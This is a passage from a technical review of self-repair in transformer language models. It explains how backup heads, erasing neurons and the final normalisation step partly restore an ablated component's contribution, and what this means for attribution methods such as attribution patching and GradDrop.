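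With a better quantisation grid, model size had a similar effect to the one seen under ablation. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55 percent in Pythia-410M to 91 percent in Pythia-12B, and from 41 percent in OPT-125M to 98 percent in OPT-6.7B. The rise in Pythia was uneven, partly because the 1.4B and 2.8B models never lost the intended half a logit, even with 40 and 170 heads quantised, respectively. The smallest Pythia model repaired less than half of the damage from quantisation but all of a comparable loss from ablation. Quantisation is milder but alters more heads, so it may affect some that would otherwise have compensated.

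The pruning experiment gave similar results. Gupta and colleagues zeroed half of all attention heads, sparing the copy-suppression heads. When they picked the heads at random, repair was close to zero and had no consistent relation to model size. When they searched for sets that included as many of the top ten retrieval heads as possible, repair was positive in every model and smaller in the larger ones.

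*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested whether a network responds to the size of a disturbance or to what is missing. MambaVision is a vision model that has more than one type of layer. The paper compared removing a block, one unit of the network's stack, with disturbances of the same size at the same position that were unrelated to what the block had computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance. This is evidence against the idea that compensation is only a general reaction to being disturbed, though the result may not carry over to language models.

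### Redundancy in vision-language models

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed each model pictures of objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what color a strawberry usually is. They kept only the cases in which the model answered "red" to this question and "blue" when asked about the picture. In each model they identified a group of 8 to 24 attention heads that help it answer from memory. They set these heads' outputs to zero at the last position, one at a time and then all together, and counted how often the answer flipped to the color in the picture.

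| Model | Heads in the group | Flips, whole group ablated | Flips, most effective single head ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7% | 18.1% |

In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5 percent of the answers that the whole group of heads flipped could not be flipped by any single head. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3 percent, because one head, 15.7, accounts for most of the effect. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends on the architecture. Size may matter too, since the larger model in both the Qwen-VL and PaliGemma pairs relies less on any one head. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, but Pythia shows a similar difference, with one main responding head at 1B and 34 at 12B.

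A high rate of redundancy can occur without self-repair. If the right answer leads by 2 logits and ten heads each contribute 0.3, removing any one head leaves a lead of 1.7 and the answer stands. Removing all ten leaves a deficit of 1 and the answer flips. No other component has changed its output, so there has been no repair. A flip only shows that the margin crossed zero. Lietzow and colleagues found that single ablations cut the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so the heads do contribute individually. To distinguish this kind of redundancy from self-repair, they would also have to compare those cuts with the heads' direct effects.

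*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) raises the same difficulty. Its single-head ablations suggested that many heads help move information from the image to the text. The experimenters then ablated many heads at a time to reduce the influence of interactions between them. When each trial removed more than half of the heads, they needed fewer heads to explain the model's behavior equally well.

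### Why the figures differ

McGrath and colleagues found about 70 percent repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and Gupta and colleagues found 32 percent in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The gap can't be attributed to the models because the experiments differ in almost every respect. McGrath and colleagues replaced one whole layer's output at the last position with outputs from other prompts, while Gupta and colleagues zeroed selected heads, spread over several layers, at every position.

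Some of these choices measurably affect repair within a single model. Pythia-410M made up for more than all of a 0.8-logit loss, but for only about 80 percent of the larger loss when Gupta and colleagues removed its top ten retrieval heads. Removing several heads at once can also remove some that would have compensated for the others. The replacement value matters too, because zero ablation changes the length of the final vector more than mean or resample ablation does, so normalisation has a larger effect.

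The measured effect of removing a head can also depend on how the ablation is coded. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of ablating the same heads in the same model on the same inputs, which differed only in where they intervened inside the layer. The effects of individual heads were almost uncorrelated between the two versions (r = 0.057), and the versions shared none of their five most important heads. One version was faulty and came from existing code that nobody had audited.

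The studies also measure different tokens. McGrath and colleagues measure the token the model ranks first, while Rushing and Nanda measure the actual next token in the cases where a head promotes it most strongly. Those are probably the cases where a component that suppresses confident predictions would weaken its suppression most after the head is removed, so Rushing and Nanda's selection may favor repair. Gupta and colleagues measure the difference between the logits of two names, which misses any response that raises or lowers both equally.

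*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning in people and language models, found that attribution and ablation effects for individual heads were strongly correlated on its test items. A strong correlation does not rule out uniform repair. If the network restored exactly half of every head's contribution, every ablation effect would be half the size of the attribution, and the correlation would still be perfect. The result does suggest that, on those items, repair did not vary as wildly from head to head as it did on individual tokens in Pythia-410M.

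Nearly all of these measurements detect repair through direct effects, so they are less informative about early layers. Ahmad and colleagues point out that this method becomes less reliable with distance from the output, and they give this as the reason every compensating component found so far is in a late layer. An early component that rebuilt lost information for others to use might have almost no direct effect of its own. Rushing and Nanda call the same restriction a strong limitation of their work, so the concentration of repair in late layers may partly reflect where their method can detect it.

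## How do erasing neurons and normalisation restore a lost signal?

Backup heads restore a lost signal by contributing more than they did before, but some repair happens without them. The final normalisation step can restore part of a lost logit by itself. Some neurons also cancel part of a head's output, and they cancel less once that output is gone. Rushing and Nanda traced both mechanisms on ordinary text. They found that normalisation supplied part of the repair, although they had expected attention heads and MLP layers to do nearly all of it.

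### A smaller divisor

Take an ablation in the last layer, so that it changes nothing but the final vector. Let v be that vector in the intact run and σ its scale, so that the answer's logit is v·w/σ. (GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which also has some linear steps. Rushing and Nanda fold those into the neighboring weights and keep only the division.) The ablation adds Δh, the replacement output minus the original one, and the new vector has its own scale σ′. The new logit is

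(v·w + Δh·w) / σ′ = (σ/σ′) × (v·w/σ) + (σ/σ′) × (Δh·w/σ).

On the right, v·w/σ is the old logit and Δh·w/σ is ΔDE, the change in the head's direct effect at the intact scale. Subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × logit + (σ/σ′) × ΔDE.

If σ′ equals σ, the logit changes by ΔDE. If the final vector has become shorter, σ/σ′ is greater than one, and dividing by σ′ scales up everything that is left. Suppose the old logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and σ/σ′ is 1.02. Then the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the normalisation has repaired 0.29.

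Subtracting ΔDE from both sides gives the repair directly:

self-repair = (σ/σ′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE).

The repair therefore depends mainly on the size of the answer's logit and on how much the vector shrank, and hardly at all on the head's own contribution. If a head contributing only 0.1 had shortened the vector by the same amount, the repair would have been 0.298, about three times what was lost. This helps explain why repair sometimes takes absurd values when stated as a percentage of the direct effect.

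The division also multiplies every token's logit by the same factor, so in this simple case it can't change which token is ahead. Suppose a rival token in the example has a logit of 14.7, so the answer leads by 0.3 in the intact run. Removing 0.5 from the answer's logit leaves it at 14.5, which is 0.2 behind. Rescaling raises the answer to 14.79 and the rival to 14.99, so the answer still trails by 0.2. Normalisation has restored more than half of the answer's lost logit, but the other token now has the higher logit. Rushing and Nanda give the general rule that normalisation repairs one token relative to another by (σ/σ′ − 1) times the difference between their logits. A ratio of 1.02 repairs 0.2 logits when the tokens are 10 logits apart, but only 0.05 when they are 2.5 apart, which is roughly GPT-2 small's margin on the indirect object task.

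To check that this matters in real models, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head and froze the outputs of all later components. They then compared letting the final scale change with holding it fixed. Letting it change recovered a significant part of the logit, even though no later head or neuron could respond.

### Why ablation shortens the final vector

The final vector is the sum of the head's output h and everything else, u, so its squared length is |u|² + 2u·h + |h|². Zero ablation removes both the overlap term 2u·h and the head's own squared length |h|². Resampling replaces h with the head's output on an unrelated prompt, which has about the same length but no particular alignment with u, so only the overlap term is lost. Mean ablation replaces h with an average of many outputs, which is usually shorter than a typical output, so it restores less length than resampling does.

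Suppose u has length 10, h has length 1, and u·h is 1.5. The squared length is 104 in the intact run, 100 after zero ablation and about 101 after resampling, so the ratio σ/σ′ is 1.020 for zero ablation and 1.015 for resampling. If the head's output had no overlap with the rest of the vector, resampling would leave the length unchanged, while zero ablation would still shorten the vector slightly.

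Rushing and Nanda attribute the overlap to components often being correlated. When a head strongly promotes a token, other components are probably promoting it too, so their outputs point partly the same way. The effect should therefore be strongest on tokens where the head has a large direct effect. They measured the ratio for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well, on the 2 percent of a million tokens where its direct effect was largest. The final scale shrank on 90.66 percent of those tokens under resample ablation, 98.75 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. Normalisation therefore did not help on the remaining 9 percent or so of tokens under resample ablation.

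Even a small ratio can matter. Removing one last-layer head can shorten the vector by around 5 percent, which gives a ratio of about 1.05. In the example with a logit of 15, that would raise the remaining 14.5 to about 15.3, which is higher than before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda saw this happen with another last-layer head in Pythia-160M, which they picked to illustrate the point. Zero ablation raised the correct token's logit in some cases where the head had been helping it. Only normalisation can have caused this, since nothing else follows that head.

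Zero ablation doesn't always distort the scale more than the alternatives. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 small, all three kinds of ablation changed the scale by similar amounts, but for another, the change under zero ablation was more extreme.

### Neurons that erase less

Anti-erasure requires a later component that reads the ablated component's output. An MLP neuron computes an activation from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, back to the stream. If the vector points against w, the neuron lowers the answer's logit, and a stronger activation lowers it further.

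If a head's output raises the activation of such a neuron, the neuron behaves like the later component in the erasure network. Removing the head lowers the activation, so the neuron suppresses the answer less.

Rushing and Nanda count a neuron as erasing a head's output only if that output causes the neuron's opposing effect. If an earlier component drove both the head and the neuron, the two might always have opposite effects on the answer, but ablating the head would leave the neuron unchanged and no repair would follow.

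McGrath and colleagues had found whole MLP layers that erase. To see which neurons are responsible, Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, whose output the last MLP layer takes as input. They kept the 2 percent of tokens on which that layer repaired the most, and for each one found the neuron that repaired the most. On many of these tokens, the neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole almost always raised the logit, so a researcher who looked only at its total effect would miss the erasing neurons within it.

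These neurons were chosen because they repair a lot, so the size of their response proves little. The sign of their initial effect is more informative, because a neuron could also have repaired by starting near zero and becoming positive, as a backup does. But choosing neurons by how far they rose favors those that started low.

In a second experiment, Rushing and Nanda measured how concentrated the repair is. They ablated one head with a large average direct effect in each of four models and recorded what every neuron in the final MLP layer did on the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most made up for at least 10 percent of the direct effect of head 30.8 in over 40 percent of cases. The layer has 11,008 neurons, so an equal share for each would be about 0.01 percent.

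The neurons that repair the signal vary from token to token. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda took the tokens with the most repair and listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each. No neuron appeared in more than 16 percent of the lists. They noticed that the same neurons often recur within one prompt, and suspect that different neurons handle different kinds of erasure. Some may be suppression neurons, a type identified in earlier research that lowers the probabilities of groups of related tokens. A short list of erasing neurons compiled from one set of prompts may therefore not hold for others.

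On a narrow task, the same neuron can erase signal across many prompts. Ahmad and colleagues found individual neurons in four instruction-tuned models that, on average over hundreds of statements, oppose the model's verdict on whether a statement is true. These neurons oppose the verdict less as the signal behind it weakens. The study's prompts all share one template, whereas the Pile contains many kinds of text.

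A layer's response also involves more than a few neurons. In the four models, about 60 percent of the final layer's neurons hardly changed, and the rest mostly changed by small amounts that partly cancel. In Pythia-410M, the thousand neurons that repaired most accounted for only around half of the total change, counting increases and decreases alike as positive. Suppose three neurons restore 0.15 logits each while hundreds of others together remove 0.25. The layer's net repair is 0.20 logits, less than half of the 0.45 that the three restored. Rushing and Nanda often found that a few top neurons added up to nearly all of a layer's repair, but they gave no summary figure because small changes in the set-up could alter it.

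The evidence that the repairing neurons are erasers is also weaker in Llama-7B, the largest model. Only its very top repairing neuron had a negative direct effect in the intact run, whereas in GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models most of the top ones did. The neurons below it may have repaired by contributing more in favor of the answer, which would make them closer to backups.

### Dividing the repair between heads, MLPs and normalisation

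To find out how much each mechanism supplies, Rushing and Nanda split the self-repair of an ablated head into three parts:

self-repair = Σ ΔDE of later heads + Σ ΔDE of later MLP layers + normalisation.

The normalisation term is what remains after subtracting the direct effects of the heads and MLP layers, which were measured using the final σ from the intact run. It therefore includes the full effect of the change in σ, both on the logit that was already there and on any changes in the other components' outputs.

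The split between normalisation and other repair depends on which run's scale is used to measure contributions. Suppose a logit of 15 is the sum of thirty components that contribute 0.5 each, and removing one of them raises the ratio σ/σ′ to 1.02. At the scale of the ablated run, each of the 29 remaining components contributes 0.51, so a table of contributions would show 29 small repairs totalling 0.29, even though none of these components has changed its output. At the scale of the intact run, each still contributes 0.5, and the whole 0.29 counts as normalisation. Gong and colleagues used each run's own scale when they tabulated the shift from the name movers to the backups, so their table has no separate entry for normalisation.

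On the tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, normalisation compensated for around 30 percent of that effect on average across many layers. Rushing and Nanda call this figure a share of the head's direct effect when they report the measurement, but a share of the self-repair in their introduction and discussion. The two shares can differ widely. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.4, so the repair is 0.6. If other heads supply 0.1 of this, MLP layers 0.2 and normalisation 0.3, then normalisation restores 30 percent of the direct effect but supplies half of the repair. The calculation divides by the direct effect, so the measurement supports only the first description. Rushing and Nanda treat the 30 percent as a sign that the mechanism matters and not as a precise quantity, partly because they had to cap each token's percentage at 100.

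Later experiments give smaller figures. The table gives each one with its own denominator.

| Experiment | What was altered | Normalisation's share |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda, several models | One head at a time, resampled | About 30% of the head's direct effect |
| Gong and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Three name movers, set to zero | About 20% of the growth in the backups' ablation effects |
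| Gupta and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | Ten retrieval heads, set to zero | About 14% of the total repair of the margin |
| Ahmad and colleagues, three instruction-tuned models | One or two neurons, shifted toward their value on the opposite statement | At most 4.5% of the change in a later neuron's contribution |

The GPT-2 XL figure measures the margin between two names, which is only a few logits, so rescaling adds little to it. Rushing and Nanda's figure measures the full logit of the correct token, which is much larger, so the same change in scale adds much more. They also looked only at tokens where the ablated head was strongly promoting the answer, which is where they expect the vector to shrink most.

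When Gong and colleagues froze every normalisation scale in GPT-2 small, the average growth in the backup heads' ablation effects fell only from 0.076 to 0.062. The other heads' average growth fell further, from about zero to −0.030. Rescaling had evidently been inflating the apparent importance of heads that have no special role as backups.

Ahmad and colleagues report the smallest share, most likely because of how they intervened. They moved each neuron that carries the true/false verdict toward its value on the opposite statement, in some runs by up to four times the distance to that value, rather than deleting it. Reversing a signal need not shorten the final vector. If that vector has length 10 and a component of 4 along a neuron's output direction, removing the component reduces the squared length from 100 to 84. Reversing it to −4 leaves the squared length at 100, and pushing it further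 makes the vector longer.

Their measurements fit this account. On 50 pairs of statements for each of three models, the ratio σ/σ′ after a full swap lay between 0.992 and 1.080. With the largest shifts it fell to 0.890 for true statements in Qwen2.5-7B, so normalisation was reducing every contribution. Ahmad and colleagues calculated how much rescaling alone would change the contribution of one strongly responding neuron in each model. In Qwen, the neuron lowered the verdict margin by 2.86 on true statements in the intact run and raised it by 4.08 at the largest shift, a change of 6.94. Multiplying −2.86 by 0.890 would have moved it by only 0.315, or 4.5 percent of the change. This is the highest share in any of the twelve conditions they tabulated, and in half of them rescaling alone would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the observed change.

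Ahmad and colleagues' strongest argument holds whatever the size of the ratio. Dividing by a positive number can change the size of a neuron's contribution but can't turn opposition into support, and the neurons they examined did switch from opposing to supporting. Normalisation therefore can't be the main cause of those responses. They acknowledge that this is little evidence about ordinary ablation. They expect deletion to shrink the vector and would keep a frozen scale as a control in any experiment that deletes a neuron. Their 4.5 percent is therefore compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent.

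### Taking normalisation out of the measurement

Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or freezing the normalisation at its intact values, to keep the scale from affecting an ablation. Freezing only the final scale removes the term in the formula above but leaves the normalisation steps inside the network free to change. When the stream is shorter, those steps enlarge the remaining signals before a later head or neuron reads them, which may change how strongly it responds. In their split, Rushing and Nanda count any such change toward the heads and MLP layers. Gong and colleagues froze these steps too.

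A more drastic option is to use a model without normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes fine-tuned GPT-2 models, up to the size of GPT-2 XL, that run without LayerNorm, and tests interpretability methods on them. Without the changing scale σ, the logit is a plain sum of the components' contributions, so direct logit attribution gives each component's direct effect exactly. Gradient-based estimates of an ablation's effect can still be inexact, because attention and MLP layers respond nonlinearly to their inputs. A neuron could also still cancel what an earlier head wrote, so attribution and ablation could still disagree in these models.

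## Why would training produce self-repair?

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair surprising because nobody removes attention heads from a language model in ordinary use. Protecting the model against their removal therefore looks like a waste of parameters. Some researchers explain self-repair by assuming that training rewards robustness to missing parts. Others treat it as a by-product of how the model handles ordinary text, or of the ablation itself.

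### Dropout

Wang and colleagues, who found the backup heads in GPT-2 small, suspected that dropout caused them. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. This may have optimized the model to work with faulty parts.

Training that sometimes removes a head could favor backups. Suppose a head puts the right answer 2 logits ahead of the only alternative. The model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right answer, is then 0.127. Without the head, the two answers are level and the loss is 0.693. If training removed the head in one step out of ten, the average loss would be 0.184, and a backup that supplied the missing 2 logits would bring it back to 0.127. If training never removed the head, the backup would not reduce the loss. Standard dropout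 lies between these cases because it zeroes scattered entries and rarely a whole head.

McGrath and colleagues consider the dropout hypothesis disproved because they found the Hydra effect in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout or stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random. McDougall and colleagues also report evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout. Self-repair can therefore arise without dropout, but dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. Testing this would require comparing models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

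*Scheduled DropHead* (2020) comes close to that comparison. It trained translation models with and without a method that drops whole attention heads. With the method, more heads could be pruned without significantly harming the translations, and the most influential heads mattered less. But the method may simply have spread the work more evenly across heads, so that removing any one did less damage. Translation quality after pruning can't distinguish that from self-repair, in which the surviving heads change their output.

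Experiments on corrupted inputs give similar results. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only clean sequences. The models still often gave the right number when some of the earlier ones were corrupted. At first, accuracy fell to half when 40 percent of positions were corrupted. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, it took 90 percent. Garg and Beck treat recovery from bad input as a different problem from recovery after ablation, and number sequences are an easy case because a few intact terms can be enough to work out the rule. The gain from training on corrupted sequences makes it more plausible that dropout contributes to self-repair, but the experiment doesn't test this.

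### Natural dropout

McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself could act as a substitute for dropout. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its loss, might occasionally break a component. Layers that could compensate for it would then help during training, even though they provide no benefit afterward. The researchers stress that this "natural dropout" is a conjecture.

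The conjecture depends on how often components break during training. In the earlier calculation, a backup lowered the average loss by 0.057 when the main head was missing in one step out of ten. If the head were missing in one step out of ten thousand, the same backup would lower the loss by only about 0.00006. Components would have to break often or for long periods for training to favor a head that serves only as a backup. McGrath and colleagues analyzed a finished model, so they could not see whether any component had failed during training.

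Backups may not need this kind of reward, because they may be useful for other tasks. Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to favor perfectly redundant components, but they expected components to look redundant on a narrow task. Rushing and Nanda found that some of the backup name movers in GPT-2 small move names on more general text. Training can keep a head that is useful on other text even if it does nothing on the indirect object prompts.

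McGrath and colleagues also list superposition as a possible cause. In superposition, a network packs more features into its activations than the activations have dimensions, so the features overlap. They do not explain how this would lead to compensation.

### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda favor the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer updates the residual stream to reduce the error in its current prediction of the next token. Several heads in different layers can do the same job, such as copying a name. An early component writes a signal that the job is needed, the first capable head does it, and that head's output also signals that the job is done. If an experimenter ablates that head, the early signal remains in the residual stream and activates a later head, so self-repair doesn't require a mechanism that prepares for damage.

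Their evidence for the "done" signal comes from adding a head's output on a normal run to the residual stream that the same head reads, then running the model again. Some heads, which they call self-repressing, then contributed less. Their main example is head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, whose direct effect fell further as they added its output at one, three and five times its normal strength. This is expected if the head's output acts as a "done" signal for any component that reads it. Other heads were self-reinforcing and contributed more, and some showed a mixture of the two. Adding a large vector also makes the residual stream vector longer, so the normalisation before the head shrinks everything else the head reads. Repeating the test with an unrelated vector of the same length would show how much of the fall comes from this shrinking.

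In a second experiment, Rushing and Nanda fed the backup name movers the residual stream that the main name movers read, and the backups began to move names. They see this as a sign that both groups respond to the same signal. But the swap has the same effect as zeroing every attention head and MLP layer in between, including the main name movers, so it partly repeats the ablation that first revealed the backups. It also shows that the backups can start moving names without anything the intervening layers compute.

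The idea that the earliest capable head performs the task also doesn't fully fit the layout of GPT-2 small. Backups 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Heads in one layer all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so these two backups can't respond to the output of those name movers.

Gupta and colleagues ran a more direct test on the Pythia models. They removed the retrieval heads' output from the inputs of selected later heads, while every other component still received it. If a signal sent directly from the retrieval heads normally kept the backups inactive, this cut should have activated them. Instead, the backups' average contribution barely changed or fell slightly, although it rose when the retrieval heads were removed entirely. The copy-suppression heads did respond to the cut, by lowering the answer's logit less. Something other than the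 missing direct input must activate the Pythia backups, perhaps a signal that passes through intermediate components. In GPT-2 small the link seems more direct, since the name movers' own output lowers the backups' attention to the answer.

Previous-token and induction heads seem not to be repaired, which Rushing and Nanda count as evidence against their iterative inference hypothesis, though later tests on induction heads gave mixed results. They suggest that models may need these basic operations on every prompt and so dedicate heads to them. Other jobs may be hard to repair because they take several heads working in sequence. For example, the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, rely on earlier heads to find the repetition, and a single later head could not easily redo all of that. Iterative inference therefore predicts repair mainly for simple jobs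 that many heads can do.

### A side effect of ablation

Ablating a component may create combinations of activations that no text could produce. The model was never trained to respond to them, so its response may serve no purpose. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful. They changed their minds after learning that normalisation supplies part of the repair, because that part is just arithmetic. They warn that other instances may be equally uninteresting.

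This explanation works well for normalisation and less well for the rest. If the model were only reacting erratically to strange activations, the later layers should make the answer worse about as often as better. Yet the average response of many heads favours the lost answer. The MambaVision finding that compensation depends on what the removed block had computed also counts against this explanation, as does the repair seen after milder damage such as quantisation.

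Repair could still be a by-product of later components doing what they normally do on ordinary text, where their input also varies in strength. Ahmad and colleagues take this view, arguing that later components already respond in proportion to the strength of their input before any ablation.

### Calibration

Copy suppression is the best-understood example of self-repair that results from a component's normal function. On the indirect object task, the negative heads seem harmful because they lower the logit of the correct name. Across the training data, however, lowering the logit of a confidently predicted token can reduce the loss.

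Suppose the earlier heads promote a word that has already appeared, and the model gives it a probability of 95 percent, but the word is right only 70 percent of the time. If there is only one alternative, the average loss is 0.93. A later head that cuts the word's lead by 2.1 logits reduces its probability to 70 percent and the average loss to 0.61, even though the head makes the right answer less likely in most cases. The repair seen after an ablation would then be a by-product of this suppression.

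McDougall and colleagues found this benefit on web text. The 5 percent of predictions where head 10.7 in GPT-2 small made the most difference accounted for half of its reduction in loss. In a sample of these predictions, 80 percent involved copy suppression. After the phrase "easy-to-guess Adobe", for example, the head made the model less likely to predict another "Adobe" and more likely to predict "passwords". But McDougall and colleagues say they do not know why models form such heads. The benefit to the finished model makes it plausible that training produced the heads for this reason, but does not establish it.

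Negative heads may also work differently in other models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes one in GPT-2 medium, head 19.1, that may lower the repeated name's logit directly without affecting the heads that promote the right name. If so, the head corrects a likely error rather than hedging. Weakening it would then hurt the right answer, so it could not produce repair the way the negative heads in GPT-2 small do.

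Checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, give some evidence about the order of events. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that Pythia models go through an early phase in which they choose the repeated name more often than the right one. At step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-160M chose the right name on only 32 percent of prompts, while its loss on ordinary text was still falling. All nine additional training runs of models this size had a similar dip.

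Dahiya and Blondin traced this drop to heads that copy the repeated name. When they replaced those heads' outputs with an average from other prompts, the margin for the right name rose in every model they tested. The head that does most to suppress the repeated name in the finished 160M model was hardly active during the drop, giving the repeated mention less than one percent of its attention. Its influence grew as accuracy recovered. When they copied the finished head's parameters into the early model, at 160M, 410M and 1B, they recovered between 35 and 68 percent of the improvement in the margin that the rest of training would bring.

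Copying therefore came before the head that restrains it, as the calibration explanation predicts. But this head lowers the wrong name's score, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the right name's score on the same task. Dahiya and Blondin also studied the models' preferences, not their response to ablation.

Gupta and colleagues studied the suppression that produces repair more directly. In Pythia models of four sizes, they measured how far the margin in the middle layers overshoots its final value, and how much the copy-suppression heads subtract from it, at ten checkpoints per model. The two broadly developed together, both growing in some periods and both staying weak in others. This fits their suggestion that suppression corrects the overshoot, but they did not intervene in training. They also caution that copy suppression can't account for the margin's whole fall from its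 peak, since part of the fall depends on how one normalises the intermediate layers.

Even if calibration explains the suppressors, it doesn't explain the backups, and in models such as Pythia-1B nearly all of the repair came from other attention heads.

### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible. Calibration is close to a special case of iterative inference, since a head that lowers an overconfident guess reduces its error. Dropout could add to both by encouraging more heads to learn the same job. The side-effect explanation accounts for normalisation's part in self-repair, whatever causes the rest. The explanations disagree most about backup heads. Dropout and natural dropout imply that training keeps these heads because components sometimes go missing, while iterative inference implies that they would exist even if no component ever went missing.

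One experiment that could separate these possibilities is to train copies of a small model on the same data from several random starting points, some without dropout, some with ordinary dropout and some with whole heads dropped, then ablate the main heads and measure the responses of backups and suppressors separately. If dropout contributes, the backups should respond more strongly in the copies trained with it. If calibration is the reason for the suppressors, their suppression should weaken by similar amounts in all the copies.

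Testing natural dropout requires checkpoints from training, which researchers could search for heads whose contribution collapses, then check whether later heads become better at replacing them. They could also disable a head for part of training and compare the result with an undisturbed run. That would show whether breakage can create backups, but not whether heads break often enough on their own to do so.

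Researchers could test the side-effect explanation by running the intact model on prompts where the name movers write little. If the backups write more on those prompts, their response is part of ordinary processing. If they respond only after an ablation, the response is more likely an artifact. The prompts would need careful matching, because whatever weakens the name movers may also affect the backups.

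## What does self-repair do to attribution scores and attribution graphs?

Direct logit attribution counts only what a component itself adds to the logit, so it leaves out self-repair. On larger models, researchers often use gradient scores and attribution graphs. Gradient scores estimate the effect of an ablation without running it, so they include some of the later layers' response. Attribution graphs trace an answer back through the features that are active on one prompt. They can show a later feature that cancels part of a signal, but they have no node for a backup that becomes active only when the signal is removed.

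### Estimating ablations from gradients

Ablation needs a separate run of the model for every component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, treating the same neuron at each position as a separate component. Attribution patching estimates the effects of ablating all of them from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training.

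The experimenter runs the model on the intact prompt and on a partner prompt, often one with a different answer, and records every component's output in both. The backward pass gives the gradient ∂Y/∂z, which is how fast the model's output Y changes when a component's output z changes slightly. If z′ is the component's output on the partner prompt, the estimated effect of resample ablation is

estimate = (z′ − z) · ∂Y/∂z.

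The formula treats the rest of the model as linear around the intact run. The gradient includes the paths through all later layers as well as the direct path to the logits, so the result estimates the total effect.

The toy networks from the first section show when this works. The erasure network outputs 0.3a and the backup network outputs 0.7 + 0.3a. Both have a gradient of 0.3, so the estimate for zeroing A is −0.3, which is exactly the ablation effect. In the switch network, C writes nothing until a falls below 0.25, so the gradient in the intact run is 1. The estimate is −1.0, but ablating A lowers the output by only 0.3. So a gradient score agrees with ablation when a later component responds in proportion to the drop in a, and with direct attribution when it responds only to a large drop.

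Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank all components by estimated effect, then run real ablations on those at the top. Underestimates matter most, because a component whose estimate is far too low never gets checked, whereas an overestimate only wastes one run.

### When direct and indirect effects cancel

Self-repair can produce this kind of error because the total effect can be a small difference between two large terms, so a small error in one term becomes a large error in the total. Suppose that replacing a component has a direct effect of −1.00 and that later layers restore 0.95, so the total effect is −0.05. If the gradient overstates the restoration by 5 percent, it gives 0.9975 and an estimated total of −0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

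Kramár and colleagues correct for this with GradDrop. They repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its value in the intact model, so the layer cannot respond to the ablation. They then average the absolute values of the estimates, dividing by one less than the number of layers because the pass that drops the component's own layer always gives zero.

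Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers, the component is in layer 5 and layer 9 does all the repair. With layer 9 held, the estimate is −1.00. Dropping the component's own layer gives zero, and the ten other passes still give −0.0025. The corrected score is (1.00 + 10 × 0.0025) / 11, or about 0.093. This is nearly 40 times the uncorrected score, enough to move the component up the ranking. It is also almost twice the true total effect, because it averages one direct effect with ten estimates of the total. GradDrop is therefore useful for deciding what to check, but not for measuring the size of an effect.

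They tested the correction on Pythia-12B with a prompt that names the city Barcelona and asks for the country, using Beijing in the partner prompt. For the three neurons with the most serious underestimates that GradDrop corrected, they divided the size of the direct effect by that of the total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, while the median for all components with a direct effect was 0.77. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, the first two ratios mean that later layers undid about 81 and 92 percent of the direct effect. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between different indirect paths.

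The cancellation depends heavily on the pair of prompts, and averaging over many pairs reduces the benefit of GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend their full method, AtP*, for a single pair and suggest omitting GradDrop when there are many.

A more basic problem is that the evaluation judges every estimate by ablating one component at a time. If later layers restore a component's contribution completely, plain attribution patching may correctly estimate its total effect as zero. GradDrop might rank it at the top, but the follow-up ablation would find no effect and remove it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their standard can miss such components, and they question whether a gradient method needs to find them, since direct effects take little compute to calculate for every component. But if a component that only prepares information for later layers also has a backup,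 neither direct attribution nor single ablation would find it.

### Attention that moves to a duplicate

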